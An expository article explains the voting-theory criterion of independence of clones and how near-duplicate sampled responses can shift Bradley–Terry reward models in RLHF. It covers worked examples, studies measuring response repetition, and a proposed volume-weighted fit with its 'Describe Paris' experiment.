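# Independence of clones: how near-duplicate responses distort preference aggregation in AI alignment

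## What are clones, and why should adding one not change the result?

A voting rule satisfies independence of clones if adding a candidate whom every voter ranks right beside an existing one cannot change the outcome for anyone else on the ballot. Researchers studying elections introduced this criterion in the 1980s. It has since become relevant to language models because developers train them on people's choices between sampled responses, and many responses to the same prompt say the same thing in slightly different words.

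*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) illustrates the fault that the criterion rules out with a group voting on where to have dinner. In the group, 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% prefer an Indian one. Somebody then points out that the Chinese restaurant has two floors and argues that each floor should count as a separate option. Hardly anyone cares about the floor, and the 52% split evenly over which floor they rank first and which second. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, each floor now gets 26% and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%, even though nobody has changed their mind about either restaurant.

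### Training on human feedback as an election

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way to fit a language model to what people want. In its basic form, developers first sample responses to a prompt and show them, usually two at a time, to human annotators, who pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, typically a neural network, to score responses in a way that matches the annotators' choices as closely as possible. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

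The middle step acts as an election, because annotators disagree with one another and the reward model still has to assign a single number to each response. Conitzer and colleagues call this an implicit and "rather intransparent or flawed" way of aggregating preferences. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, treat the annotators as voters, the responses as candidates, and the fitting procedure as the voting rule. The match is imperfect because an annotator usually compares a few pairs instead of ranking all the responses, and the procedure scores every response instead of picking a winner. A copy can therefore harm RLHF even when the top response stays the same, since the language model trains against all the scores.

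Near-duplicates are also much easier to find among AI responses than among political candidates. Delemazure (2026) points out in *Independence of Approximate Clones* that two candidates are unlikely to be ranked next to each other on every ballot of a large election, because some voters always have unconventional preferences. But replacing one adjective in a response with a synonym, an example from Procaccia and colleagues, is enough to create a near-duplicate. A language model sampled several times on one prompt may well produce such pairs by accident.

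### Tideman's definition

The axiom comes from Tideman (1987). *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* opens with a school election in which Tideman, aged 12, was a candidate for class treasurer against Michelle. After a quick calculation, Tideman also nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If all of Charlotte's voters had Michelle as their second choice, Michelle would have won a two-way race by 23 to 13.

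Tideman defines a set of clones as two or more candidates, but not all the candidates, such that no voter ranks a candidate outside the set between any two of them or tied with any of them. If *a* and *a′* are clones and *x* is outside the set, every voter who prefers *a* to *x* also prefers *a′* to *x*, and every voter who prefers *x* to *a* also prefers *x* to *a′*. Voters may rank the clones among themselves however they like.

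A voting rule is independent of clones if two conditions hold whenever one member of a clone set leaves the ballot:

1. Some member of the set wins afterwards if and only if some member won before.
2. Each candidate outside the set wins afterwards if and only if that candidate won before.

The same conditions, applied in reverse, cover the addition of a clone. They leave open which of the clones wins. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) constructs an election with 12 voters in which instant runoff, a rule that satisfies the axiom, elects one clone although nine of the 12 prefer the other. The paper also studies a stricter axiom, composition consistency, which requires the rule to choose the right clone as well. The choice between clones matters much more for a political party with several would-be leaders than for two responses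 that differ by a synonym.

The case for the axiom is that a clone adds no information about how voters rank the other candidates. Every voter who preferred the Indian restaurant to the Chinese one still does. If adding a clone changes the result anyway, then the result depends on who drew up the list of options, and anyone who can add to the list can steer the result. In RLHF the list usually comes from sampling a model, so the number of copies of an answer depends on how often the model produces it, which need not be related to what annotators think of it.

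The definition depends only on rankings, so candidates can be clones without being similar. Tideman's idea was that voters place clones very close together in some shared mental space, but Berker and colleagues note that two extremists from opposite ends of politics also count as clones if every voter ranks them at the bottom. Two bad responses with nothing in common could meet the definition in the same way.

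### A looser notion of clones, and a far stronger axiom

Conitzer and colleagues mention a second, "more liberal" notion of clones, based on majorities instead of individual voters, which they attribute to a 1996 paper by Laffond, Lainé and Laslier. Under this notion, *A* and *B* are clones if, for every other candidate *X*, a majority prefers *A* to *X* exactly when a majority prefers *B* to *X*. Suppose three voters have the rankings *A X B*, *B X A* and *A B X*. Both *A* and *B* beat *X* by two votes to one, so they are clones in the majority sense, although two of the three voters put *X* between them. Berker and colleagues correct the attribution, explaining that the 1996 paper defines the majority version for tournaments, where the only data are who beats whom, and that its separate definition for voters' rankings is equivalent to Tideman's. The voter-by-voter definition is the natural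 one for near-duplicate responses, since each annotator ought to see the two as almost the same.

Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives is much more demanding than independence of clones, though readers who know some voting theory may confuse the two. Arrow's condition requires that the group's preference between *A* and *B* depend only on how individuals rank *A* against *B*, whatever other options are on the ballot and however little they resemble *A* and *B*. Arrow proved in the 1950s that if a rule meets this condition, accepts any set of individual rankings, always returns a consistent group ranking and respects unanimous preferences, then it copies the ranking of one fixed person.

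Suppose three voters rank three candidates *A B C*, *C A B* and *B C A*. By two votes to one, they prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. If a rule elects *A*, removing the loser *B* leaves a race between *A* and *C*, which *C* wins by majority vote. The same problem arises if the rule elects *B* or *C*. So if a rule picks one winner here and follows the majority in two-candidate races, removing one of the losers will change the winner. This supports Delemazure's description of independence of losers, the single-winner form of Arrow's condition, as "already very strong". Independence of clones doesn't apply to this election, because for each pair of candidates some voter ranks the third between them. Reasonable rules can satisfy independence of clones because it applies in fewer cases.

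### How clones do harm

In the restaurant vote and the class election, the similar candidates split their own support. Under other rules, a clone can instead help its own side. The standard example is Borda's rule, which gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. Dividing a candidate's total by the number of voters gives the sum of its win rates against all its rivals.

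Suppose 60% of voters prefer *A* to *B* and the other 40% prefer *B* to *A*. Then somebody adds *B′*, a slightly worse copy of *B* that everyone ranks just below *B*. Now 60% of voters rank the options *A*, *B*, *B′*, and 40% rank them *B*, *B′*, *A*.

| | Win rate against *A* | Win rate against *B* | Win rate against *B′* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | **1.2** |
| *B* | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | **1.4** |
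| *B′* | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | **0.4** |

*B* overtakes *A*, even though 60% of voters still prefer *A* to *B*. The gain comes from the contest between *B* and its copy, which *B* wins on every ballot. One such copy overturns any majority smaller than two thirds, and nine overturn a majority of 90%. The reversal depends on voters agreeing that the copy is worse. If they split evenly between *B* and *B′*, each gets only 0.9 and *A* stays ahead.

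A clone can also decide a contest between two other candidates, and for this nobody needs to prefer one copy to the other. One of Tideman's examples has 48 voters and five candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 9 | *v w x y z* |
| 8 | *w v x z y* |
| 15 | *x z y w v* |
| 16 | *y z v w x* |

Here *v* and *w* are clones, and so are *y* and *z*. Under Borda's rule *y* wins, but *x* would win without *w*. This is because *w* loses to *y* by 14 votes and beats *x* by 18, so including it raises the score of *y* and lowers that of *x*. How voters rank *v* against *w* doesn't affect this. In a set of sampled responses, a second copy of a mediocre answer could likewise determine which of two better answers wins.

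### Which rules pass

Tideman examined 13 existing rules and found only two that were fully independent of clones. One was the alternative vote, now usually called instant runoff. The other declares a tie whenever majority preferences at the top form a cycle, so it is a poor way to reach a decision. Tideman therefore devised another rule, ranked pairs, and Markus Schulze later added one that also passes. The table compares instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule with familiar rules that fail.

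| Rule | Who wins | Passes? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | The last candidate left after repeatedly dropping the one with the fewest first places and passing those ballots to their next choice | Yes | Ballots for a dropped clone go to the remaining clones |
| Ranked pairs | The top of a ranking built from head-to-head results, largest margin first, skipping any that would close a circle | Yes, with the right tie-break | A copy only repeats the original's results against outsiders |
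| Schulze | The candidate with the strongest chains of head-to-head wins over the others | Yes | A copy creates no stronger chain between outsiders |
| Plurality | The candidate with the most first places | No | Clones divide first places between them |
| Borda | The candidate with the most points for rivals ranked below | No | Each copy on the ballot hands out extra points |
| Copeland | The candidate that beats the most rivals head to head | No | Beating a candidate and its copy counts as two wins |

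In the restaurant vote, instant runoff drops one of the two floors, its 26% moves to the other floor, and the Chinese restaurant wins by 52 to 48 as it did at the start. Tideman objected that instant runoff can reject a candidate who would beat every rival head to head, and that a candidate can lose by moving up on somebody's ballot. Ranked pairs avoids both problems. Tideman proved that it is independent of clones in elections without certain ties, and conjectured that the same holds in all other elections. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, then found that the original version fails in a small range of cases and added a tie-breaking rule to fix it.

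Tideman considered keeping the existing voting rule and deleting clones before counting, but he disliked having a procedure that works differently when it finds clones. A single voter who ranks an outsider between two candidates who would otherwise be clones can switch the whole count from one method to the other. The same concern applies to responses that are nearly but not exactly alike. Even rules that are independent of exact clones don't guarantee a stable result for near-clones. Delemazure proves that with four or more candidates, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze can all change their result when either of two near-clones drops out, however small the share of voters who separate the pair.

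### The warning about RLHF

The restaurant example comes from section 7.1 of the paper by Conitzer and colleagues, who apply the idea to language models in only a few sentences. They write that restaurants are rarely clones, but that it "may be quite common" for two chatbot responses to be very close to each other, so the axiom matters more for chatbots. They add that Borda's rule, which some standard approaches to RLHF use implicitly, "badly violates" the axiom. For the link to Borda, they cite Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), who showed that the usual fitting procedure ranks responses by their average win rate. The paper's first version, *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (2024), has the restaurant example and the point about similar responses, but not the remark about Borda.

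This short argument comes from a position paper written to set out a research agenda. It reports no experiment and proposes no remedy. Its claim that near-identical responses may be common is a plausible guess, not based on a count from an actual set of comparisons.

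## How do near-duplicates change what a reward model learns?

Near-duplicates change a learned reward by changing the rivals that each response faces. The reason lies in the formula that developers commonly use to turn annotators' choices into scores, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that an annotator prefers response *y* to response *z* with probability

P(*y* beats *z*) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*t*))

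Here *r*(*y*) is the reward of *y*, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time.

Developers then look for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising a loss, to which each comparison contributes

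log(1 + exp(−(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser))))

A comparison adds almost nothing to the loss if the winner already has a much higher reward than the loser, and a large amount if the loser has the higher reward. When annotators want different things, no set of rewards can satisfy all of them, so minimising the loss produces a compromise.

### From the loss to the Borda score

The compromise has a simple description in an idealised case. Suppose that there are unlimited comparisons for one prompt, and that the reward model can give each response any score, whatever it gives the others. Let *D* be the distribution from which the compared responses come, and let P(*y* beats *z*) now stand for the actual share of annotators who prefer *y* to *z*. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof:

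1. Differentiate the average loss with respect to the reward of one response, *y*. The slope is *D*(*y*) times the average of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) − P(*y* beats *z*) over rivals *z* drawn from *D*. In words, it is proportional to the win rate that the rewards predict for *y*, minus the win rate that *y* actually has.
2. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the predicted and actual average win rates of every response are equal. The actual average win rate is the response's Borda score.
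3. The average of σ(*t* − *r*(*z*)) over all rivals *z* increases with *t*. A response with a higher reward therefore has a higher Borda score, and the other way round, so the two put the responses in the same order.

Zermelo published the equation in step 2 in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Anderson and colleagues stated the result about the order in 2009, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved it for RLHF. Their version covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. It assumes that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, and adds a small penalty on large rewards so that the loss always has a minimum. The penalty doesn't affect the order.

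The Borda score averages the shares P(*y* beats *z*) over *D*, so copies can change the score without changing any of the shares. Adding a second copy of a response doubles the weight of comparisons against that response in every response's average.

### One copy, a different winner

Procaccia and colleagues constructed a small population in which this changes the top response. It has three types of annotator and three responses, with the same three rewards in rotation:

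| | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of *a* | ln 100 | ln 10 | ln 1 |
| Reward of *b* | ln 10 | ln 1 | ln 100 |
| Reward of *c* | ln 1 | ln 100 | ln 10 |

Each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own rewards. Because the rewards are logarithms, a type 1 annotator prefers *a* to *b* with probability 100 / (100 + 10), or 91%. The probability is also 91% for type 2 annotators, but 1% for type 3. Across the whole population, *a* therefore beats *b* 64% of the time. The next table gives all the win rates before and after adding an exact copy of *c*, counting a response's comparison with itself as a draw.

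| | Against *a* | Against *b* | Against *c* | Sum | Against the copy of *c* | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | **1.59** | 0.45 | **2.04** |
| *b* | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | **1.50** | 0.64 | **2.14** |
| *c* | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | **1.41** | 0.50 | **1.91** |

Before *c* is copied, *a* ranks first. Afterwards *b* does, because *b* usually beats *c* and *a* usually loses to it, so a second contest against *c* gives *b* 0.64 and *a* only 0.45. The ranking changes even though nobody's opinion of any response has changed. *c* remains last, so it doesn't benefit from being copied.

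With the same win rates, any of the three responses can come first if the right one appears often enough. *b* overtakes *a* once *c* and its copies make up more than about 42% of the candidate set, regardless of how the remaining places are split between *a* and *b*. With five copies of *a*, one *b* and one *c*, the sums are 3.61 for *c*, 3.59 for *a* and 2.94 for *b*, so *c* wins. A response can even lose its lead by appearing too often, as *a* does here, because its copies give extra wins to *c*, which beats it.

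### Majority labels don't help

Ignoring the size of each victory does not avoid the problem. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce the annotators' choices on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the reward. The fitted rewards then follow Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat.

In the population above, *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*. Each has one win, so all three tie. Adding a copy of *c* gives *b* a second win and puts it first. If a draw counts as half a win, *c* and its copy have 1.5 wins each, and *a*, the Borda winner on the original list, drops to last with one.

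Majority labels also make the copy's effect larger in this case. With the original win rates, an unpenalised Bradley–Terry fit puts *a* ahead of *b* by 0.12 before the copy is added and behind by 0.10 afterwards. With majority labels, the gap goes from zero to 1.06 in favour of *b*, because a 64% majority counts as if it were unanimous.

### How small errors in the reward grow

A reward difference of 0.1 looks harmless, since it corresponds to a win rate of about 52.5%. But training the language model on the rewards can magnify their errors. This training also penalises the language model for moving too far from the base model that it started as. If the training works perfectly, the probability of response *y* under the trained model is

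π(*y*) ∝ π_base(*y*) × exp(β*r*(*y*))

where π_base(*y*) is its probability under the base model and β says how strongly the training favours reward over staying close to the base. (Some papers use β for the strength of the penalty, in which case the reward is divided by it.)

Strong optimisation can turn a slight change in the reward into an almost complete change in what the model writes. Suppose the base model is equally likely to produce *a* and *b*. With β = 1, the fitted rewards for the original list make *a* 1.13 times as likely as *b*, and adding the copy of *c* makes *b* 1.10 times as likely as *a*, a change hardly any user would notice. With β = 50, *a* is about 400 times as likely as *b* without the copy, and *b* is about 140 times as likely as *a* with it.

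### Copies that take extra probability

Copies can also distort a result even when the rewards are exactly right. This happens if a system picks from a finite list with probability proportional to exp(reward) and counts every entry separately, or if a model of human choice assumes that people do. Economists call it the red bus, blue bus problem. A commuter who is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus chooses each half the time. If the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the formula gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the bus share rises from a half to two thirds. A sensible forecast would leave the car at a half and give each bus a quarter.

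The formula for the trained language model needn't have this fault, because it includes the base model's probabilities. If the base model splits one answer's probability between two paraphrases with equal rewards, the trained model gives the pair the same total probability it would have given the single answer. The fault appears when each paraphrase receives a full share.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, showed how the same problem can enter RLHF. In their version of the bus example, an annotator chooses a favourite pet from "dog", "cat" and "feline". IIA again stands for independence of irrelevant alternatives, but unlike Arrow's condition on group rankings, here it means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever else is on the list. Adding "feline" must then make "dog" less likely to be chosen as well as "cat", even though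 people who prefer dogs would still choose "dog".

The proofs use a simplified population called a dichotomy model, which has two kinds of annotator and two categories of message. Each annotator gives a reward of 1 to every message in their preferred category and 0 to all others, and picks at random among messages they like equally. The reward model has to learn only two numbers, one per category.

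Suppose 60% of annotators prefer category 1, and each query asks them to choose the best of three responses, two from category 1 and one from category 2. The majority splits evenly between the two category 1 responses, so the three responses receive 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. Fitting rewards to these shares puts category 2 ahead by ln(4/3), or 0.29. With one response from each category, the shares would be 60% and 40%, and category 1 would lead by ln(3/2), or 0.41.

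Xu and colleagues prove that with three or more responses per query, and enough data, the trained model can end up producing only the category the minority prefers. This happens whenever the majority's share of annotators is smaller than its preferred category's average share of responses in queries that contain both categories. Suppose the majority prefers category 1 and the base model produces it 80% of the time. That average is then 60% with three responses per query and 66% with four, so a 60% majority loses with four. With two responses the average is always 50%, so the majority wins. The same result holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

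Developers can partly avoid this by turning larger queries into pairs, but the result depends on how they form the pairs. In the three-response example, if they record the chosen response as the winner against each of the others, the category 2 response would still beat each category 1 response by 40 to 30. Asking annotators for a full ranking would favour category 1 instead, because 60% of them would rank both category 1 responses above the category 2 response.

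Two other training methods fail in this population even with pairs. In inclusive learning, the language model's own log-probabilities serve as the rewards. To match the 60 to 40 split, each message in category 1 should be one and a half times as likely as each in category 2. But if category 1 has 10 messages and category 2 has 100, the less popular category 2 receives 87% of the probability. As category 2 grows, the share of category 1 falls towards zero. The paper proves a similar result for sequence likelihood calibration, a related method. It infers that both methods would favour long answers, since there are many more ways to write an answer in a thousand words than in ten.

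The paper also tests the failure on a neural reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied concise answers, and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who wanted a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. They chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of queries, whether a query had one answer from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. When trained on pairs, the reward model predicted about 70% of choices on new pairs. When it was trained on the four-answer queries instead, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but the paper reports results for only one prompt, with no human annotators.

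### When copies do no harm

Xu and colleagues conclude that the flaw "is not pronounced" in the usual method, which fits a reward to pairs. But the population of *a*, *b* and *c* shows that fitting to pairs is not always safe. Whether it is safe depends on how well the Bradley–Terry model can describe the whole population.

The Bradley–Terry model describes the pairwise choices in the dichotomy model perfectly. A reward gap of ln(3/2) between the categories predicts the 60 to 40 split, and equal rewards within a category predict even splits. If a set of rewards predicts every pair correctly, the slope in step 1 is zero for any distribution *D*, so copies have no effect on the fitted rewards. No such rewards exist for *a*, *b* and *c*. If *a* beats *b* 64% of the time and *b* beats *c* 64% of the time, Bradley–Terry implies that *a* beats *c* 76% of the time, but it actually does so 45% of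 the time. The fitted rewards must therefore mispredict some pairs, and the number of copies affects which ones.

Copies are therefore harmless, given enough data, if all annotators share the same rewards and choose according to the formula. With a penalty on large rewards, copies may still change the sizes of the rewards slightly, but not their order. The dichotomy model shows that copies can also be harmless when annotators disagree. Copies do harm only when annotators disagree, or otherwise depart from the formula, in a way that a single set of rewards can't reproduce.

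Real reward models also depart from the theory because they compute all scores from the same parameters instead of storing a separate score for each response, so learning about one response changes the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward calculated as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers. A reward that follows Borda scores would never do this. The theorem about Borda scores is therefore an idealisation and can't predict exactly how a copy will affect a neural network. The cause of the distortion remains, however, because comparisons with a frequently sampled answer still make up more of the loss. In an experiment with descriptions of Paris, Procaccia and colleagues found that near-duplicates changed which topic a neural reward model scored highest.

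### How repetitive are sampled responses?

Whether this matters in practice depends on how unevenly models sample the possible answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest measurement of repetition. It used 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots, sampled 50 responses to each request from each of more than 70 models, and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. It converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical.

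In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same request was above 0.8, whereas responses to different requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models were also similar, with the average for each pair of models ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

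These scores overstate how many responses are near-duplicates. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models and looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same style. But the pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains.

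For the Borda score, the share of responses that express each idea is more informative than the average similarity, because *D* would still give each answer equal weight if every answer had the same number of copies. Schaeffer and colleagues measured these shares for one request. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses and a sculptor, the next most common image, in 18.4% (some responses contained several images). A response's average win rate against such a sample would mostly measure how it does against river metaphors.

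This example is extreme because time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. The most effective rewordings of the prompt, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, cut the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35% across the topics. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that nobody has measured how much people repeat each other on the same requests. The lack of a human comparison matters for the debate about whether AI narrows human creativity, but not for reward learning, where a crowded list has the same effect whatever caused the crowding.

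Neither study counts near-duplicates in a dataset that developers used to train a reward model. Such datasets may include more factual questions, draw on different models or leave out repeated answers. The studies also don't test whether annotators value similar responses almost equally, which is part of what makes two responses near-duplicates. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of responses and found that annotators often disagreed, so disagreement, one of the conditions for harm, is common on open-ended requests. But they didn't check whether the disagreement had a pattern that a single set of rewards can't reproduce.

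## Can near-duplicates be discounted when the reward model is trained?

Exact copies are easy to handle before training. If two responses have identical features, developers can pool their comparisons and treat them as one response. Procaccia and colleagues note that this step is enough to make the standard fit independent of exact clones. In the population of *a*, *b* and *c*, pooling *c* with its copy restores the original list, and *a* stays first. But a language model rarely writes the same long answer twice word for word, so pooling exact copies would leave most repetition in place.

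To catch paraphrases as well, developers would have to choose a cutoff for how similar two responses may be. *CommunityBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Reddit comments, rejects candidate options whose similarity to another option is 0.8 or more. Such filters take little compute, but they can remove real alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues found, using other embeddings, that responses expressing different ideas often score above 0.8.

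A cutoff also lets a tiny difference in similarity decide whether a paraphrase counts as a full extra response, at 0.79, or not at all, at 0.80. A similar all-or-nothing effect discouraged Tideman from deleting clones before a count. Procaccia and colleagues conclude that no preprocessing can make the standard fit robust to near-duplicates.

### A definition for near-duplicates

Their own requirement is that the rewards change only slightly when the new response is only slightly different from an old one. Let *M* be the candidate set, *r* the rewards learned from it, and *r′* the rewards learned after somebody adds a response *x′*. A fitting procedure is robust to approximate clones if for every *M* and every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that, whenever *x′* lies within distance ε of some *x* in *M*,

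|*r′*(*x*) − *r′*(*x′*)| ≤ δ, and |*r*(*z*) − *r′*(*z*)| ≤ δ for every *z* in *M*.

The definition requires that, for any tolerance δ > 0, a new response close enough to an existing one receives a reward within δ of it and changes no existing reward by more than δ. An exact copy is at distance zero, so it must meet every tolerance and therefore can't change any existing reward. The definition thus includes independence of exact clones.

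This criterion is stricter than Tideman's axiom, which protects only the winner. A procedure that kept the same response on top but doubled its lead when a clone was added would satisfy Tideman's axiom and fail this criterion. The stricter test is appropriate when the language model trains against all the scores.

The definition is also more lenient in that it applies only to representative data, where the observed win rate of every pair equals the true rate in the population. With few comparisons, two identical responses can have different win rates by chance. Comparisons with the copy are then extra evidence about the original, and a procedure that ignored them would waste data.

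### The weighted fit

The remedy that Procaccia and colleagues propose, the weighted MLE, keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but gives crowded responses less weight. It treats each response as a point in a space *S* of possible responses, for example a space of text embeddings. Each point of *S* belongs to the nearest candidate, and the weight *w*(*y*) is the share of the volume of *S* that belongs to *y*, with ties split evenly. The procedure then looks for the rewards that minimise

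−Σ *w*(*x*) *w*(*y*) P(*x* beats *y*) log σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)) + (λ/2) Σ *w*(*x*) *r*(*x*)²

The first sum runs over pairs of candidates. The second runs over single candidates and penalises large rewards, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The penalty must also be weighted, because otherwise splitting a response into two copies would penalise the same reward twice. If all the weights are equal, the result is the standard fit, apart from the strength of the penalty.

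Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with three responses at corners of a unit square, then add a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1). The last column of the table shows what happens if the copy is ten times closer.

| Response | Original weight | With a copy at (0.9, 1) | With a copy at (0.99, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 | 0.371 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.249 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
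| The copy | – | 0.395 | 0.377 |
| **(1, 1) and its copy together** | **0.375** | **0.420** | **0.380** |

If every response counted equally, the pair's share would rise from a third to a half. With the weights, it rises from 0.375 to 0.42, because adding the copy slightly shrinks the regions belonging to the other two corners. The protection is therefore partial when the copy is at any positive distance from the original, and becomes exact only as that distance goes to zero.

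The weighted fit ranks responses by their weighted average win rate, Σ *w*(*y*) P(*x* beats *y*), instead of their Borda score. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* each have a weight of one third. If *c* shares its third with a copy, the weighted averages don't change and *a* stays first.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof needs an assumption about annotators called Lipschitz continuity. There must be a constant *K* such that no annotator's rewards for two responses differ by more than *K* times the distance between them. The argument then goes from the old loss to the new one in three steps:

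1. **Change the weights.** Keep the old candidates but use the new weights, giving *x* the combined weight of *x* and *x′*. A copy at distance ε moves an amount of volume at most proportional to ε, so the loss changes by a similarly small amount. The penalty makes the loss curve upwards around its minimum, which limits the change in the rewards to a multiple of √ε.
2. **Split the response.** Replace *x* with *x* and *x′*, and pretend that *x′* has exactly the same win rates as *x*. The equations for the best rewards stay the same, so no reward changes, and *x* and *x′* receive equal rewards.
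3. **Change the win probabilities.** Give *x′* its true win rates. By the Lipschitz assumption, these differ from the pretended ones by at most a multiple of ε, so the rewards again move by at most a multiple of √ε.

These multiples depend on *K*, λ and the smallest weight in the candidate set, and the paper doesn't estimate them for real annotators. The theorem shows that a sufficiently close copy is harmless but leaves open whether a typical paraphrase is close enough. Halpern and colleagues restate the definition with a single ε that works for every candidate set, but the proof only establishes an ε that depends on the set.

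The version that Procaccia and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025 has the same method, theorem and experimental results as the January preprint. They now state that *S* must have finite volume, and they describe the weighted fit in the experiment as "more robust", where they had written in the preprint that it "performs better". The new wording is more accurate, because the experiment measures how much the rewards change, not whether they are good.

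### The "Describe Paris" experiment

The experiment tests both fits on a single request, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions, each with a focus on food, art or romance, and also played the annotators. There were three types of annotator:

| | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really likes | Romance | Food | Art |
| Mildly interested in | Art | Romance | Food |
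| Very uninterested in | Food | Art | Romance |

These are the preferences of the *a*, *b*, *c* population, with romance as *a*, art as *b* and food as *c*. The researchers collected 1,000 comparisons. For each one, they drew two topics at random, had the model write a description of each, and had it choose between the descriptions while playing a randomly drawn annotator. For a second dataset of the same size, they added "restaurants" to the topics as a near-copy of "food", so about half of the descriptions concerned eating instead of a third.

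They then trained small neural networks on embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results over 20 runs. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward on the original data, but art had the highest after they added restaurants to the list. This is the switch from *a* to *b* that the theory predicts. With the weighted fit, each topic's average reward stayed roughly the same.

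To compute the weights, the researchers converted the embeddings to 1,500 coordinates. Nobody can calculate volumes exactly in so many dimensions for thousands of responses, so they drew 100,000 random points from the unit cube and counted how many were nearest to each response. Each dataset had 2,000 descriptions, so each description was nearest to 50 points on average.

The cube is a doubtful choice because the random points were far from all the descriptions. OpenAI's embeddings have length 1, whereas a random point in a 1,500-dimensional unit cube is typically about 22 from the origin. Which description was nearest may have depended as much on the cube's position as on crowding. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that much of the cube may not correspond to reasonable answers. They repeated the test with points whose coordinates were within a factor of two of observed ones, and romance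 came first both with and without the copies.

The experiment supports the method in a case designed to show the problem. It uses no human annotators, doesn't compare the method with simpler remedies such as a similarity filter, and doesn't train a language model on the resulting rewards. Ordinary answers to the prompt may also not divide so sharply into topics, as the paper acknowledges.

### Who decides what is close?

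Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, distance and reference space, so the designer has to specify when responses are close instead of finding duplicates. These choices can decide the winner. For example, with *c* at (0, 0), *a* at (1, 0) and *b* at (1, 1) in the unit square, their weighted average win rates are 0.46, 0.53 and 0.52, so *a* wins. Extending the reference space by one unit to the left adds only area that is nearest to *c*. This raises *c*'s weight from 0.375 to 0.69, and *b* then beats *a* by 0.58 to 0.49, even though the responses and people's preferences are the same.

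Equal volume is therefore not neutral. It can give a strange answer a large weight merely because nothing else is near it, and it counts regions of nonsense as fully as regions of sensible text. But the standard fit isn't neutral either, because it weights answers by how often they were sampled, and developers may never notice that they have made this choice. Procaccia and colleagues present their weights as one simple scheme among several that could work, and suggest testing others.

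A small edit can also reverse a response's meaning. "You can take these two medicines together" and "You can't take these two medicines together" may have similar embeddings, but any careful annotator would value them very differently. The Lipschitz assumption then holds only with a very large *K*, so the guarantee covers only much smaller distances. Weighting is still safer than merging, which would give both sentences the same reward. Under the weighted fit, each sentence keeps its own comparisons, so with enough data and a separately fitted score for each response, the dangerous sentence can still receive a low reward. The risk is greater with a neural network, because comparisons between two low-weight responses contribute very little to the loss, and the network may not learn the difference well.

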